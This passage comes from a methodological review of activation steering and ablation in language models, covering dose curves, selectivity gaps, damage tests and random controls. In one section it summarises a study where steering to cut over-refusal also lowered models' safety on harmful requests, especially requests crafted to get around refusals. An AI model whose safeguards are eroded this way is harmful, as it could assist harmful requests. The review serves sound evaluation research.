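| Gemma-3-12B | more often | 2,320 | 1,434 | 0.62 |

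Pinto computed gain ratios for all of these except Gemma, which was added to the study later. In all five cases, the ratio was above 1 at some doses and below 1 at others. It went from 0.07 to 1.11 for Llama, and from 10.05 to 0.84 for Qwen2.5-7B when that model was steered to decline more often.

The midpoints explain most of this. Llama needs a higher dose in the agent setting than in chat, so a low dose that works in chat does almost nothing in the agent setting, and the ratio is close to zero. Qwen2.5-7B needs a lower dose in the agent setting, so its ratio starts high. At high doses the chat and agent curves are both near their final level, and the ratio is close to 1 whichever way the midpoint moved. The ratio was 1.00 for Llama at a dose of 9 and 1.04 for Qwen2.5-7B at a dose of 53, with overlapping confidence intervals.

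The final levels in the chat and agent settings differed by at most 0.013. Pinto does not conclude from this that efficacy hardly changed, because steering that suppresses a behaviour may bring it near zero in both settings however common it was before. The evidence for shifts in both directions is weaker than it looks in the table. Llama is the only model whose midpoint clearly rose, and the confidence interval for that rise includes zero if the fit excludes the doses that failed the comparison with random directions. Fitting other S-shaped curves instead of the logistic changed the size of some shifts by up to a factor of three but not their direction. Still, the objection to the gain ratio doesn't depend on the exact shifts, and it applies equally to a selectivity score that compares target effect and damage at one dose.

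The table also shows how well the relative dose works as a unit. The midpoints in chat differ by a factor of up to 479, and dividing them by the length of each model's activations reduces this to 21.7. Pinto describes this as removing about 96% of the spread, but on a logarithmic scale, which is more natural for ratios, it removes only half. Most of the remaining spread comes from Gemma, and without it the factor is 2.7. The same relative dose can still be strong for one model and weak for another.

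### Floors and ceilings

A measure has a ceiling when it cannot go any higher and a floor when it cannot go any lower. Either can hide a change inside the network. Suppose a test has two possible answers per question, the model always picks the more probable one, and steering affects all questions in the same way.

| Dose | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
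| Accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Accuracy can stay at 100% while the probability of the right answer falls from 0.95 to 0.55. Suppose this happens on a control task, where a loss of 10 percentage points counts as damage, and the target effect begins at a dose of 2. Measured by accuracy, damage begins at a dose of 8, so the gap (the ratio of the two doses) is 4. Measured by probability, damage begins at a dose of 2 and the gap is 1, so no dose produces the target effect without damage. A researcher who measured the target by probability and the control by accuracy would find a wide gap that came entirely from using different measures.

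Floors can have the opposite effect. Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that words related to the target concept can become more probable but still be too rare to show up in sampled text. A word whose probability rises from 0.001% to 0.05% is fifty times as likely but will probably not appear in a hundred draws. The target effect then seems to begin later than it did, and the gap looks narrower than it is.

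A behaviour's starting rate also limits how far steering can reduce it. Pinto required steering to move the target behaviour by at least 25 percentage points in chat. A behaviour that occurs in 20% of outputs cannot fall that far at any dose, so failing the requirement would not be evidence against the direction.

Probabilities are a better measure than accuracy for deciding whether an intervention reached a mechanism, because they change before any answer flips. Someone who wants to use the steered model may care more about accuracy. Reporting both takes little extra work, since one run of the model provides both.

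### Scoring only the outputs that survive

Strong interventions produce outputs that no one can score, and researchers often drop them. Khan and colleagues removed about 24% of their results at one layer because the text was degenerate. Raj excluded a prompt from all three conditions if the model failed to stop writing in any of them, which keeps the comparison between conditions fair. This removed only 12 of 288 prompts, but all 12 came from two behaviours in one model, where they made up a quarter of the prompts.

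In one of the combinations that Pinto excluded, discarding incoherent outputs reversed the result. At a dose of 43, none of the 200 chat outputs and only two of the 200 agent outputs were coherent, so the agent curve included this dose but the chat curve did not. With so few outputs, the program could not compute the uncertainty of the agent point, so it substituted the smallest value allowed, which gave the point the greatest weight. The fitted curve sloped the wrong way and put the agent's midpoint 20.4 above the chat midpoint. When the midpoints were instead read from where the responses crossed the halfway level, the agent's was 3.6 below the chat midpoint.

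*Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (Fan, 2026) shows the same problem in an ordinary dose series. Psychologists sometimes ask people to write about an event that made them grateful, or one they could not control, and then use a questionnaire to measure how they feel. Fan had Llama-3.1-8B answer such questionnaires as 100 different people, and replaced the writing task with steering along a direction computed from human participants' texts.

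| Steering strength | 0 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude rating (1 to 7) | 3.85 | 3.97 | 4.55 | 5.72 | 6.19 |
| Usable answers | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 72% |
| Sense of control (1 to 7) | 4.25 | 3.14 | 2.92 | 2.86 | 2.39 |
| Usable answers | 97% | 97% | 93% | 91% | 77% |

The data don't establish that gratitude kept rising between doses of 3.2 and 3.9, although the average rating did. The rating of 6.19 at the highest dose comes from only 72 of the 100 simulated people. The other 28 could have given any rating from 1 to 7, so the average for all 100 could have been between 4.7 and 6.4. Fan's estimate that steering at a strength of about 2.7 matches the effect of writing is more reliable, because nearly all answers were usable around that dose. The failure rates also understate how often the model failed, since Fan let it try again after a failed answer,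 up to two attempts for gratitude and three for lack of control.

Fan's unsteered condition shows that the zero-dose baseline also needs to be chosen carefully. In the simulation, the average fatigue rating was 2.21 for people who had just written about an event they could control, 2.64 for those who had written about one they could not control, and 2.65 without any writing or steering. Anyone who compared the steered answers with the first group's would attribute to steering a rise that came from leaving out the writing task.

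Unusable answers can count as damage instead of missing data. Damage could be said to begin at the dose where unusable answers rise 10 percentage points above the unsteered condition, and the effect at the dose where the rating changes by one point. The gap is the first dose divided by the second. For gratitude, the effect then begins between 2.5 and 3.2 and damage between 3.2 and 3.9, so the gap is at most 1.56. For sense of control, the effect begins at or below 1.8 and damage between 3.2 and 3.9, so the gap is at least 1.78. Both figures would be smaller if steering produced well-formed but wrong answers at lower doses, since these are not counted as unusable.

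## Which damage has to be looked for?

The gaps estimated from Fan's data count only unusable answers as damage. A questionnaire doesn't test whether the steered model could still add or translate, and if it lost either ability at a lower dose, the true gaps are smaller. Every selectivity gap has this weakness, because the damage onset is the lowest onset among the behaviours that the researcher tested. An extra test can only lower that onset or leave it unchanged, so a short list of tests can make the gap look wider than it is.

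Suppose a researcher believes a model uses a certain direction for addition, and steering along it starts to cause addition errors at a dose of 2 (the numbers here are invented). The researcher then runs three damage tests, one after another.

| Test added | Dose at which it shows damage | Damage onset so far | Selectivity gap so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| Fluency | 12 | 12 | 6 |
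| Subtraction | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |

The network and the direction are the same in every row. A fourth test might show damage at a dose of 1, leaving no clean dose. So apart from noise, a measured gap is an upper limit on the true one. Noise can make the measured gap too small, and the risk grows with extra tests, as it does with extra doses. If ten tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one is 40%.

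Subtraction errors count as damage here only because the hypothesis was about addition. If the hypothesis had been that the direction serves arithmetic in general, they would be part of the target effect and the gap would be 6. Late damage to fluency and general knowledge is evidence against generic disruption. Early damage to subtraction is evidence against the narrow account, that the direction serves only addition, but not against the broader one. A researcher who chooses between these accounts after seeing the results can report whichever gap looks better.

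### From neighbouring facts to changed inputs

The damage closest to an intervention's target is to neighbouring knowledge. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should still know how tall the tower is. Related behaviours are a little further from the target. For example, a model steered to be less cautious should still refuse a dangerous request. Fluency and general abilities, such as knowledge of history or skill at mathematics, are further away still. Researchers can test for all of these kinds of damage with changed inputs too, such as prompts in another language or prompts that contain irrelevant text.

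Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, sort damage tests into three kinds of specificity. General specificity means that steering preserves fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity means that it preserves properties closely related to the target. Robust specificity means that it still preserves those related properties when the inputs change. Of the twelve earlier benchmarks and methods they reviewed, eight had tested general specificity, two had tested control specificity and none had tested robust specificity.

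Their own main experiment concerns over-refusal, in which a model turns down a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, such as a question about making a realistic prop knife for a play. They applied five steering methods to four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters to make them answer more of these requests. For each method, they chose the dose that best separated harmless requests from harmful ones on a small validation set. The table gives the results for the simplest method, which uses the difference between average activations. Each cell shows the percentage score without steering and the change in percentage points. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

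| Model | Harmless requests answered | Safety on harmful requests | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | 84 (+8) | 97 (−4) | 55 (−7) | 45 (+5) |
| Qwen, 7B | 84 (+10) | 88 (−2) | 62 (−3) | 19 (−1) |
| Llama, 3B | 68 (+32) | 95 (−8) | 49 (+1) | 31 (+1) |
| Gemma, 2B | 63 (+18) | 92 (+4) | 29 (0) | 0 (0) |

The larger Llama model's seven-point drop on MMLU was not statistically significant, but this is weak reassurance, because a test on 500 questions couldn't rule out a loss that large, and many people would count it as damage. Gemma's unchanged GSM8K score isn't evidence that steering did no harm, because the score was already at the floor. Goyal and Daumé found that Gemma often had the correct answer in the wrong format, and that the steered and unsteered models did about equally well under more lenient grading.

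Some methods preserved general specificity but not control specificity, and one did the reverse. In the smaller Llama model, three of the five methods significantly reduced safety on harmful requests, by 7 or 8 points, with no significant loss on MMLU or GSM8K. In Qwen, a method that optimises the steering vector directly on example answers lowered the MMLU score by 29 points and the GSM8K score by 17, while safety rose by 5. Finding the damage in both models therefore required testing on both the benchmarks and the harmful requests.

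Robust specificity failed much more consistently. When the harmful requests were designed to get around refusals, safety fell in all four models, even with methods that had preserved it for plainly worded requests. The plain requests were also an easier test, because Goyal and Daumé had used such requests to choose the dose.

Steering models to answer from a text in the prompt rather than from memory produced a similar pattern, although it did not target refusals. The steered models could still answer from memory when the prompt contained no such text, but irrelevant text misled them more often than before.

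### Side effects within the safe range

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) had already found side effects at steering strengths that looked safe. The study steered the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and political views, at strengths from −20 to 20. Accuracy on MMLU held up between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply outside that range. A test on medical research questions gave similar results. Surprisingly, the range was the same for all 29 features. This suggests that the loss of general ability results from the strength of the steering and reveals little about what any one feature does.

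Within that range, a feature that is active on discussions of gender bias raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13% as the strength went from −5 to 5. If the hypothesis was that this feature governs gender bias, the collateral effect was at least as large as the target effect, at strengths that had appeared safe on the knowledge tests. Anthropic points out that the feature's label comes from the texts on which it is active, and that the label may not match the feature's effect on the output.

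A feature labelled "Neutrality and Impartiality" lowered bias scores on all nine dimensions of the test and may have slightly lowered accuracy on it. A broad effect is expected from a feature with that label, so it doesn't count against the feature as the change in age bias counts against the gender feature. Anthropic ran only five evaluations and sampled ten answers per question, so it could have missed small losses.

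Later work has been less encouraging about the safe range. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) used another method of steering by features, and the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 87% to 73%. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma models with 15 measures. Side effects generally grew with steering strength. Any steering method with a stronger target effect than a written instruction also had larger side effects on average.

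That average covers eleven tests, so it is a poor guide to where the damage occurs. One method's average loss of 0.12, on a scale adjusted for each test's range, could be a loss of 0.66 on two tests and none on the other nine. The ranking of methods did change from one side effect to another.

Gains on some tests can also cancel losses on others. Yang and colleagues found that weak steering sometimes improved abilities it wasn't aimed at, and that reversing the direction removed or reversed these gains. An unexpected gain is welcome to someone who wants to use the model, but it is a problem for a hypothesis about the direction in much the same way as a loss, because under the hypothesis the ability should not have changed. I would therefore report gains alongside the damage onset, even though they don't count as damage.

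A dose that causes little damage in English may cause more in other languages. Yang and colleagues chose a dose for each method in English and kept it fixed for prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. With the difference of average activations in the smaller model, the target effect was 0.31 points on a two-point scale both in English and in the other languages. But the loss of relevance to the user's request grew from 0.27 in English to 0.61 in the other languages, and the loss of fluency grew from 0.26 to 0.58. Relevance fell more outside English for 11 of 13 methods, and fluency did for 9 of 13.

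### What passing the protected tests leaves out

A researcher can also use the damage tests as a constraint and look for the strongest steering that satisfies it. Raj did this with three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (the likeliest continuation of a scene). For each of 56 combinations of model, behaviour and sign of steering, Raj chose the dose with the largest effect among those that kept the loss on every benchmark within a stated tolerance. Raj then froze the dose and tested it on new questions. A combination passed if the behaviour still moved as intended and the loss on each benchmark was still within the tolerance.

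| Tolerated loss (percentage points) | Combinations with a nonzero dose | Survived on new questions | Survivors as a share of nonzero doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 9 | 38% |
| 3 | 55 | 40 | 73% |
| 5 | 56 | 43 | 77% |

Raising the tolerance from 1 to 3 points changed the results a lot, but raising it further to 5 changed them little. At 1 point, the target effect held up in 23 of 24 combinations, so nearly all the failures came from the benchmarks.

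Some of those failures may be sampling error, as Raj acknowledges, because the rule compares the tolerance with the lower end of a confidence interval for the change in accuracy. Suppose steering flips 100 of 1,500 answers, 50 from right to wrong and 50 from wrong to right. Accuracy hasn't changed, but the lower end of the interval is more than one percentage point below zero, so the dose fails at a tolerance of 1 and passes at 3. A larger test would narrow the interval, so the same dose could pass at 1.

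MMLU often set the limit on steering strength for Llama 3.1, while HellaSwag often set it for the other three models. A researcher who had protected only MMLU would probably have allowed stronger steering in those three models and reported wider gaps.

Raj also tested the doses chosen at a 3-point tolerance on two tests that had not been used to choose them. Perplexity on WikiText-2, a measure of how badly a model predicts Wikipedia text, rose by 6.63% on average. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 10.24 points on average, more than three times the loss tolerated on the protected benchmarks. The GSM8K figure is rough because it comes from only 64 questions, and the loss was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 combinations.

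Raj doesn't establish why these losses didn't show up on the protected benchmarks, but the tests' design suggests an explanation. A GSM8K problem requires a written solution, which one wrong step can spoil. A model that gets each of ten steps right 99% of the time solves 90% of such problems, but at 98% per step it solves only 82%. Perplexity is sensitive because it is based on probabilities, which change before any answer does. A set of damage tests should therefore include at least one task with many dependent steps and one measure based on probabilities.

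### Fixing the tolerance in advance

Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, used a simpler rule when they steered six models towards or away from harmful tool use. They accepted a dose only if accuracy on legitimate tool-use tasks fell by at most five percentage points. They also required that none of four kinds of output failure become more than five points more common: malformed output, truncated output, calls that a program couldn't parse, and repetitive or unprintable text. The limits were the same for every model. They chose the doses on 86 tasks and then checked them on 914 others, where accuracy changed by between −2.84 and +1.20 points.

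Bonás and colleagues set a tolerance of five points, the same as the loosest of Raj's three, but the two rules treat uncertainty differently. They compared the observed loss with the limit, so with 86 tasks a dose could pass after a net loss of four correct answers. Under Raj's rule, even a harmless dose could fail on so few tasks. For example, if steering flipped eight answers, four each way, the lower end of the interval would be more than five points below zero. Using only the observed loss risks accepting a harmful dose by luck, which is why the check on 914 new tasks matters.

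That check covers only tool use in English, although Bonás and colleagues steered the models in six languages. Given what Yang and colleagues found outside English, I wouldn't assume that the damage stayed within five points in the other languages.

A tolerance in percentage points can also be too large for a weak model to exceed. MMLU has four options per question, so random guessing scores about 25%. Goyal and Daumé's Gemma model scored 29% without steering, so it could fall to chance and still be within a tolerance of five points. Qwen fell from 62% to 33%, a loss of 29 points, which is 47% of its original score but 78% of the part above chance. The last figure is the most informative, and a tolerance stated as a share of the above-chance score would apply equally to strong and weak models.

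The researcher should fix all of this before running the dose series, because a tolerance chosen afterwards can produce almost any gap. In Han and colleagues' dose series, for example, the dose at which damage began depended heavily on the threshold. The same standard should also apply to damage and to the target effect. Someone who accepts a 5-point change as the effect but requires a 20-point loss before calling it damage creates a gap by definition. The researcher can avoid a purely conventional threshold by deriving it from the damage that random directions of the same size cause.

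An adequate statement could be short. For the direction thought to serve addition, it might name subtraction, fluency, general knowledge and multi-step word problems as the damage tests, with the word problems repeated in a second language. It would define the damage onset as the lowest dose at which the model loses more than 10% of its above-chance score on any of these tests, and require the loss to recur on questions not used to find that dose. The effect onset would be the dose at which the model loses the same share of its score on addition. Afterwards, the researcher would report which test determined the damage onset, and what the gap between the two onsets would have been with a tolerance of 5% or 20%.

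## How often does an arbitrary intervention look selective?

The earlier calculation with Bayes' rule used an invented probability of 0.1 that generic disruption would produce a fourfold gap. Researchers can measure this probability instead by testing many arbitrary interventions. The results form a null distribution, the spread of outcomes to expect if the component under test is not special.

Researchers usually summarise the comparison as a p-value. If k out of B arbitrary interventions do at least as well as the real one,

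p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

Adding 1 to both numbers counts the real intervention as one of the draws, so p is never zero. The lowest possible p is 1/2 with one random control and 1/6 with five, and reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 controls. A researcher who steers along a single random direction and sees no effect therefore has fairly weak evidence, unless they already know how much the effects of random directions vary.

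### What each control rules out

A control should share everything with the real intervention except the property that the hypothesis is about. The table lists common choices.

| Control | If it has no effect, it rules out that... | It leaves open that... |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction of the same length | any push of this size would do | many other directions that the network uses would do |
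| Random heads | losing any heads would do | every head in the chosen layers matters |
| Random heads from the same layers | losing any heads in those layers would do | the chosen heads matter for every task |
| Neurons with similar activity | losing any equally active neurons would do | the chosen neurons matter for every task |
| Components chosen in the same way for another task | losing any important components would do | the components do something broader that the other task doesn't need |

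A random direction is a weak control. The small Qwen model in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* has a residual stream of 1,536 dimensions. Two random directions in that space are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of 1/√1536, or about 0.026. A random push of length 20 therefore moves the activation by only about 0.5 along any given direction. If the target behaviour depends on a few directions, a random push will barely move the activation along them, and so will a push along most directions that other behaviours depend on.

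Zeroing a neuron that is almost always silent changes almost nothing, so zeroing a random set of neurons may do little harm simply because many of them were inactive. If the researcher picked the neurons being tested by how often they are active, comparing them with a random set is unfair.

### Random heads in GPT-2

Huang measured the effect of ablating GPT-2's heads in nats. A loss of one nat divides a probability by e, about 2.72. Ablating the five heads that mattered most for copying caused an average loss of 0.412 nats per head.

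Huang compared them with 1,000 random sets of five heads. The random sets had an average loss of 0.029 nats, and 90% fell between −0.033 and 0.113. None reached 0.412, so p was 0.001, the lowest value possible with 1,000 draws. Four of the original five heads are in the first two of the model's twelve layers, where heads might matter more in general. Huang therefore drew another 1,000 sets, each with as many heads from each layer as the original set but none of the original heads. Their average loss was higher, at 0.051 nats, but again none came close to 0.412. These layer-matched sets all come from the same 31 heads, so they overlap heavily and amount to fewer than 1,000 independent comparisons.

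Both comparisons show that the five heads are unusually important for copying, but not that they are specific to it, because heads whose removal hurts everything would also beat random ones. To test specificity, Huang subtracted the loss on addition problems from the loss on copying. The difference was 0.139 nats for the five heads and averaged 0.011 for the random sets, but the random sets varied widely, with 90% of them between −0.130 and 0.163. About 77 of the 1,000 random sets, or one in 13, looked at least as specific as the real one (p = 0.078). In the larger rerun, the difference for the five heads shrank to 0.056 nats, and more than a quarter of the random sets looked at least as specific (p = 0.274).

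Even these p-values may overstate the evidence that the five heads do something specific to copying, because Huang selected those heads for their effect on copying but chose the comparison sets at random. Suppose every head contributes to both tasks by amounts that vary from head to head. The heads with the largest effect on copying will then tend to matter more for copying than for addition, even if none of them does a job that only copying needs.

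A fairer control would select heads in the same way for another task. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* makes this comparison using one task that required the model to follow a text that contradicted its memory and another that required plain recall. Removing the heads most important for following the text reduced the model's preference for the intended answer by 6.76 nats on that task and 0.35 on recall. Removing the heads most important for recall reduced it by 6.79 nats on recall and 1.90 on the other task. Selection alone can't easily explain a contrast that large, since each set of heads was selected in the same way for its own task.

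Huang's control task, addition, causes another difficulty because GPT-2 answered none of the problems correctly. If Huang had measured damage by accuracy, every set of heads that impaired copying would have looked perfectly selective, including the random ones. Log-probability avoids this floor, and also the ceiling on copying, where accuracy started at 99.5%. But a loss of 0.27 nats on problems that the model cannot solve is weak evidence about whether an ability survived. Huang did not try a control task that GPT-2 can do, which would have been more informative.

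Matched controls also cannot reveal that a program is removing the wrong thing. The faulty program that Huang found, which zeroed a slice after the heads had been mixed, still changed the model's output. Its estimate of a head's effect differed from the correct one by 0.067 nats on average, more than twice the average effect of a random head. Random heads ablated with the same program would have the same fault, so the comparison could look sound. To guard against this, Huang runs tests before the experiment to check that the intervention zeroes the requested head's slice and leaves the rest unchanged, and that removing the intervention restores the original output.

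### Tasks with only two answers

Arbitrary interventions look selective especially often when a task has two possible answers. Suppose a model classifies speakers by their speech as cognitively healthy or impaired, and correctly classifies 70 of 100 speakers in each group. An intervention then makes "impaired" more likely by the same amount for everyone, and the model correctly classifies 30 of the healthy speakers and 92 of the impaired ones.

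The intervention only shifted the model's decisions away from "healthy". A researcher might instead conclude that it cleanly removed a component for recognising healthy speakers, because performance on the other class even improved. But any intervention that affects the decision must push it towards one of the two answers, so it will look specific to one class. If another intervention pushes the opposite way, the two form a double dissociation, but this double dissociation is not evidence of two mechanisms.

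Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information*, a study of models that take speech as input. The models classified speakers as healthy or impaired, using audio or text of their descriptions of a picture. For each class, Zhao and colleagues picked the 0.5% of neurons that were active more often for that class than for the other by the largest margin. They set these neurons to zero, expecting the decision to move away from that class.

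Because the direction of the change is weak evidence, they compared its size with the effect of ablating random neurons. Each set of neurons had 20 random counterparts with the same number of neurons in every layer. Only 7 of 24 sets had a significantly larger effect than their counterparts, so in most cases choosing neurons by how they respond to the two classes gave no clear advantage over choosing them at random. In one exception, ablating a set in the model Kimi-Audio changed the answer from "healthy" to "impaired" for 88% of the healthy speakers whom the model had classified correctly. Ablating random sets did so for 16%, which is still a fairly large "class-specific" effect for neurons chosen at random.

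For the eight strongest sets, Zhao and colleagues drew another 20 controls from neurons in the same layers that were active about as often and as strongly. Six of the eight sets still had a significantly larger effect than these controls. High activity therefore doesn't account for most of the strong results.

They also tested a different decision by asking the models for the speaker's gender. The four strongest sets left the answers unchanged, whereas neurons chosen for gender changed them a great deal, so it is unlikely that the four sets affect every question with two options. Zhao and colleagues cancelled a simpler artefact, a constant preference for one letter, by asking each question with the options in both orders and averaging the results.

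Even the strongest sets of neurons may control only the model's leaning toward one answer. Zhao and colleagues found that the ablations mainly shifted the decision in one direction. Information about a speaker's health was spread much more widely, and a simple classifier could decode it from random neurons about as well as from the selected ones.

### Clean doses along random directions

*Predictive Memory Localization* gives the most direct estimate of how often an arbitrary direction has a clean dose. Its 3,000 records come from nine public question datasets. Each record has three prompts about a target piece of knowledge, three about closely related knowledge and four about unrelated knowledge. In one record, the target is how long a molecule's nuclei take to reach a certain polarisation, a related prompt is about their relaxation time, and an unrelated one is about which of Newton's laws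 explains why a moving object keeps moving.

Every prompt has a right and a wrong answer, and the measure is the margin between them:

margin = log p(right answer) − log p(wrong answer)

The experiment steered Qwen3-1.7B at two layers, along a random direction and four kinds of learned direction. The learned directions were computed separately for each record, from statements containing the right answer and statements containing a wrong one. The main doses were ±0.25 and ±0.5. A path is one direction at one layer for one record, and there were 30,000 paths.

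The thresholds also came from random directions. The target threshold was the 95th percentile of their effects on target prompts, a change of 0.175 nats per token. The damage thresholds were the same percentile of their effects on the other prompts, 0.157 nats for related knowledge and 0.125 for unrelated knowledge. A target effect counted only if it had the intended sign.

The table compares random directions with the learned type that did best at layer 7 of Qwen3-1.7B and layer 6 of Qwen3.5-2B. It also gives the same type's results at layer 9. The last column is the second percentage divided by the first.

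| Model and layer | Direction | Paths with a target effect | Paths with a clean dose | Clean share of paths with an effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, layer 7 | Random | 9.5% | 8.9% | 94% |
| | Learned | 13.1% | 12.3% | 94% |
| Qwen3.5-2B, layer 6 | Random | 8.6% | 7.2% | 84% |
| | Learned | 32.0% | 31.2% | 98% |
| Qwen3.5-2B, layer 9 | Random | 9.4% | 8.6% | 91% |
| | Learned | 15.0% | 13.8% | 92% |

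In Qwen3-1.7B, 94% of the effects along learned directions were clean, but effects along random directions were just as likely to be clean, so the 94% is not strong evidence of selectivity. The learned directions did produce target effects more often, by 3.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.3 to 4.9). The rates of damage to related and unrelated knowledge each differed by less than a point between learned and random directions, and both intervals included zero.

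The high clean share follows largely from thresholds that make damage rare. Random directions damaged related knowledge on 8.2% of paths and unrelated knowledge on the same share. Reversing a push that lowers a margin usually raises the margin, so the rate at any one dose is perhaps half of that, or about 4% on each test. If damage were unrelated to the target effect, about 0.96 × 0.96, or 92%, of the effective doses would be clean, which is close to the observed 94%.

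The threshold also largely determines how often random directions succeed. About 5% of them cross the target threshold in each direction, because it is their own 95th percentile. A stricter percentile would give fewer clean paths in both groups, so the 8.9% for random directions is useful only in comparison with the 12.3% for learned directions, not as a general rate at which arbitrary interventions look selective. If learned directions succeed by chance as often as random ones do, chance alone can explain about 72% of their clean paths at layer 7 (8.9 out of 12.3).

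The corresponding share at layer 6 of Qwen3.5-2B is only 23%, so a clean path there is much better evidence that the direction is related to the target. The doses were the same fraction of the activation's length as in Qwen3-1.7B, and the thresholds came from Qwen3.5-2B's own random responses. The clean share for learned directions was higher, at 98% against 84%. But this part of the study used 500 records, so the lower share comes from 7 of the 43 random paths with a target effect. There was also almost no difference at layer 9.

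The width of the selectivity gap is harder to judge from these results. Among learned paths with a clean dose, 76.3% had exactly one clean dose. Very few paths showed both onsets in a clear order. The target effect came first on 0.37% of learned paths, and damage came first on 0.46%. Most clean paths showed no damage within the tested range, so it is unknown how much higher the dose could have gone before damage appeared. The effects were also small. For a one-token answer, 0.175 nats changes the odds between the two answers by about 19%. In a separate test with freely written answers, steering Qwen3-1.7B along learned directions changed the wording of many answers but corrected none of the wrong ones.

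### Forecasting from a small dose

The experiment also included doses of −0.1 and 0.1, to test whether the results of weak doses could predict those of stronger ones. The measure of success was AUROC, the probability that the forecast ranks a path with a given outcome above a path without it. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Forecasts based on the unsteered margins and basic facts about the record and the method averaged 0.686 over eight outcomes. Adding measures of how well a direction separated right from wrong statements raised this only to 0.688. Adding the responses to the weak push instead raised it to 0.848, and these forecasts were nearly as good on datasets or subject areas not used to fit them. The researchers could therefore predict very little about the effect of steering along a direction from how clearly it encodes something.

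The response to the weak push on related prompts was almost enough by itself to predict later damage to related knowledge, with an AUROC of 0.840. The target response alone predicted clean doses with an AUROC of only 0.651, compared with 0.789 for the full set of weak responses. This gap makes sense because a clean dose depends on how the model responds to all three groups of prompts.

A successful forecast isn't evidence of a specific mechanism, though. If responses grow roughly in proportion to the dose, the effect of a weak push will predict the effect of a stronger one along any direction, including a random one. The forecasts are mainly useful for saving time. In a trial on 100 new records, a program used two weak pushes to choose a dose or to leave the model alone, and needed about 2.6 runs per path, compared with 26 for a full sweep. When the aim was to suppress an answer, damage to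 related knowledge fell from 6.0% of paths under a fixed dose to 1.8%. Much of this drop may have come from steering less often, since the program left the model alone on 45% of paths. The share of paths with a clean result rose only from 9.8% to 11.6%.

### Random controls across the dose range

A random direction can also have a dose curve. In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, the model followed the text in its prompt on 46.7% of 137 test items without steering. Steering along the grounding direction raised this to 56.9% at a dose of 20, 58.4% at 30 and 56.2% at 40. Random directions of the same length left it at about 45% at every dose. The table shows how much each kind of steering changed the next-token probabilities, measured by KL divergence.

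| Dose | 10 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding direction | 0.019 | 0.076 | 0.117 | 0.170 | 0.303 |
| Random directions | 0.011 | 0.041 | 0.065 | 0.095 | 0.181 |

At equal length, the random directions disturbed the model only a little over half as much as the grounding direction did. Weakness alone doesn't explain their failure, because in the dose series random steering at 30 disturbed the model more than the grounding direction did at 20 (0.095 against 0.076) and still didn't make it follow the text more often. With the same damage threshold of 0.1 as before, damage begins between 30 and 40 for random directions, a higher dose than for the grounding direction. Some of that difference may be the target effect itself, since a model that changes its answer must also change its next-token probabilities.

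The same work shows why one random comparison is not enough. One method of analysis identified a set of late-layer components that seemed to write the grounding signal into the residual stream, and removing them reduced the signal by 0.174. Removing 100 random sets reduced it by an average of 0.141, with a standard deviation of 0.108, so the chosen set's effect was well within the usual range for random sets (p = 0.36). If the only comparison had been a random set one standard deviation below the average, with a reduction of 0.033, the chosen components would have looked about five times as important as random ones. Removing the heads that mattered most for following the text reduced the signal by 0.638, more than any of the 100 random sets did.

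Having few controls can also be a problem in practical uses. *Prune to Probe* (Qi and Jiang, 2026) describes a program that decides whether a reasoning model can stop once it has stated an answer. The program briefly switches off neurons that keep the model going and checks whether this makes the model more ready to stop than two random suppressions do. It ignores moments when the random suppressions also have a large effect, which is a sensible way to screen out generic disruption. For multiple-choice questions, the targeted suppression only had to have at least as large an effect as both random ones. An arbitrary suppression would do that about one time in three, so the program depended heavily on its other checks. For mathematics problems, the targeted suppression had to increase readiness to stop by 6 nats more than the random ones did, which is much less likely to happen by chance.

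*A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* used a more demanding control than a random direction. The paper's steering direction is the difference between what selected neurons contribute to correct responses and what they contribute to failed ones. The control applies the same formula to the same number of randomly chosen neurons in each layer, so it can capture part of the real difference between the responses. This control tests whether the choice of neurons matters.

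In Qwen3-14B, this control cut needless calls when no tool was available from 42.0% to 23.9%, while the real direction cut them to 2.3%. In Qwen3-4B, the rate was 53.4% without steering and 1.1% with the real direction. Five different controls at a dose of 0.2 averaged 32.3%, with a standard deviation of 23.2 points. With a spread that wide, a single control could have shown almost no effect or come close to matching the real direction.

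The real direction also did more collateral damage than the control in five of the six models. In Qwen3-14B, correct calls on prompts that required a tool fell from 76.7% to 58.1% with the real direction and to 69.8% with the control. The direction seems to affect the model's general tendency to call tools, so it is specific to tool use but not to needless tool use. A researcher who compared only the target effects would have missed this, so researchers should run the damage tests on the controls too.

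On another benchmark, results in Qwen3-4B also depended on how neurons were chosen. Ranking neurons across the whole network instead of within each layer put 55.5% of the chosen neurons in the last five layers. At high doses, this version's effect was no longer distinguishable from that of its random control, and its output degenerated one step earlier in the dose series. A researcher who tested this version only at a high dose would find the target effect but no evidence that it depended on which neurons were chosen.

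## What determines where the effect and the damage begin?

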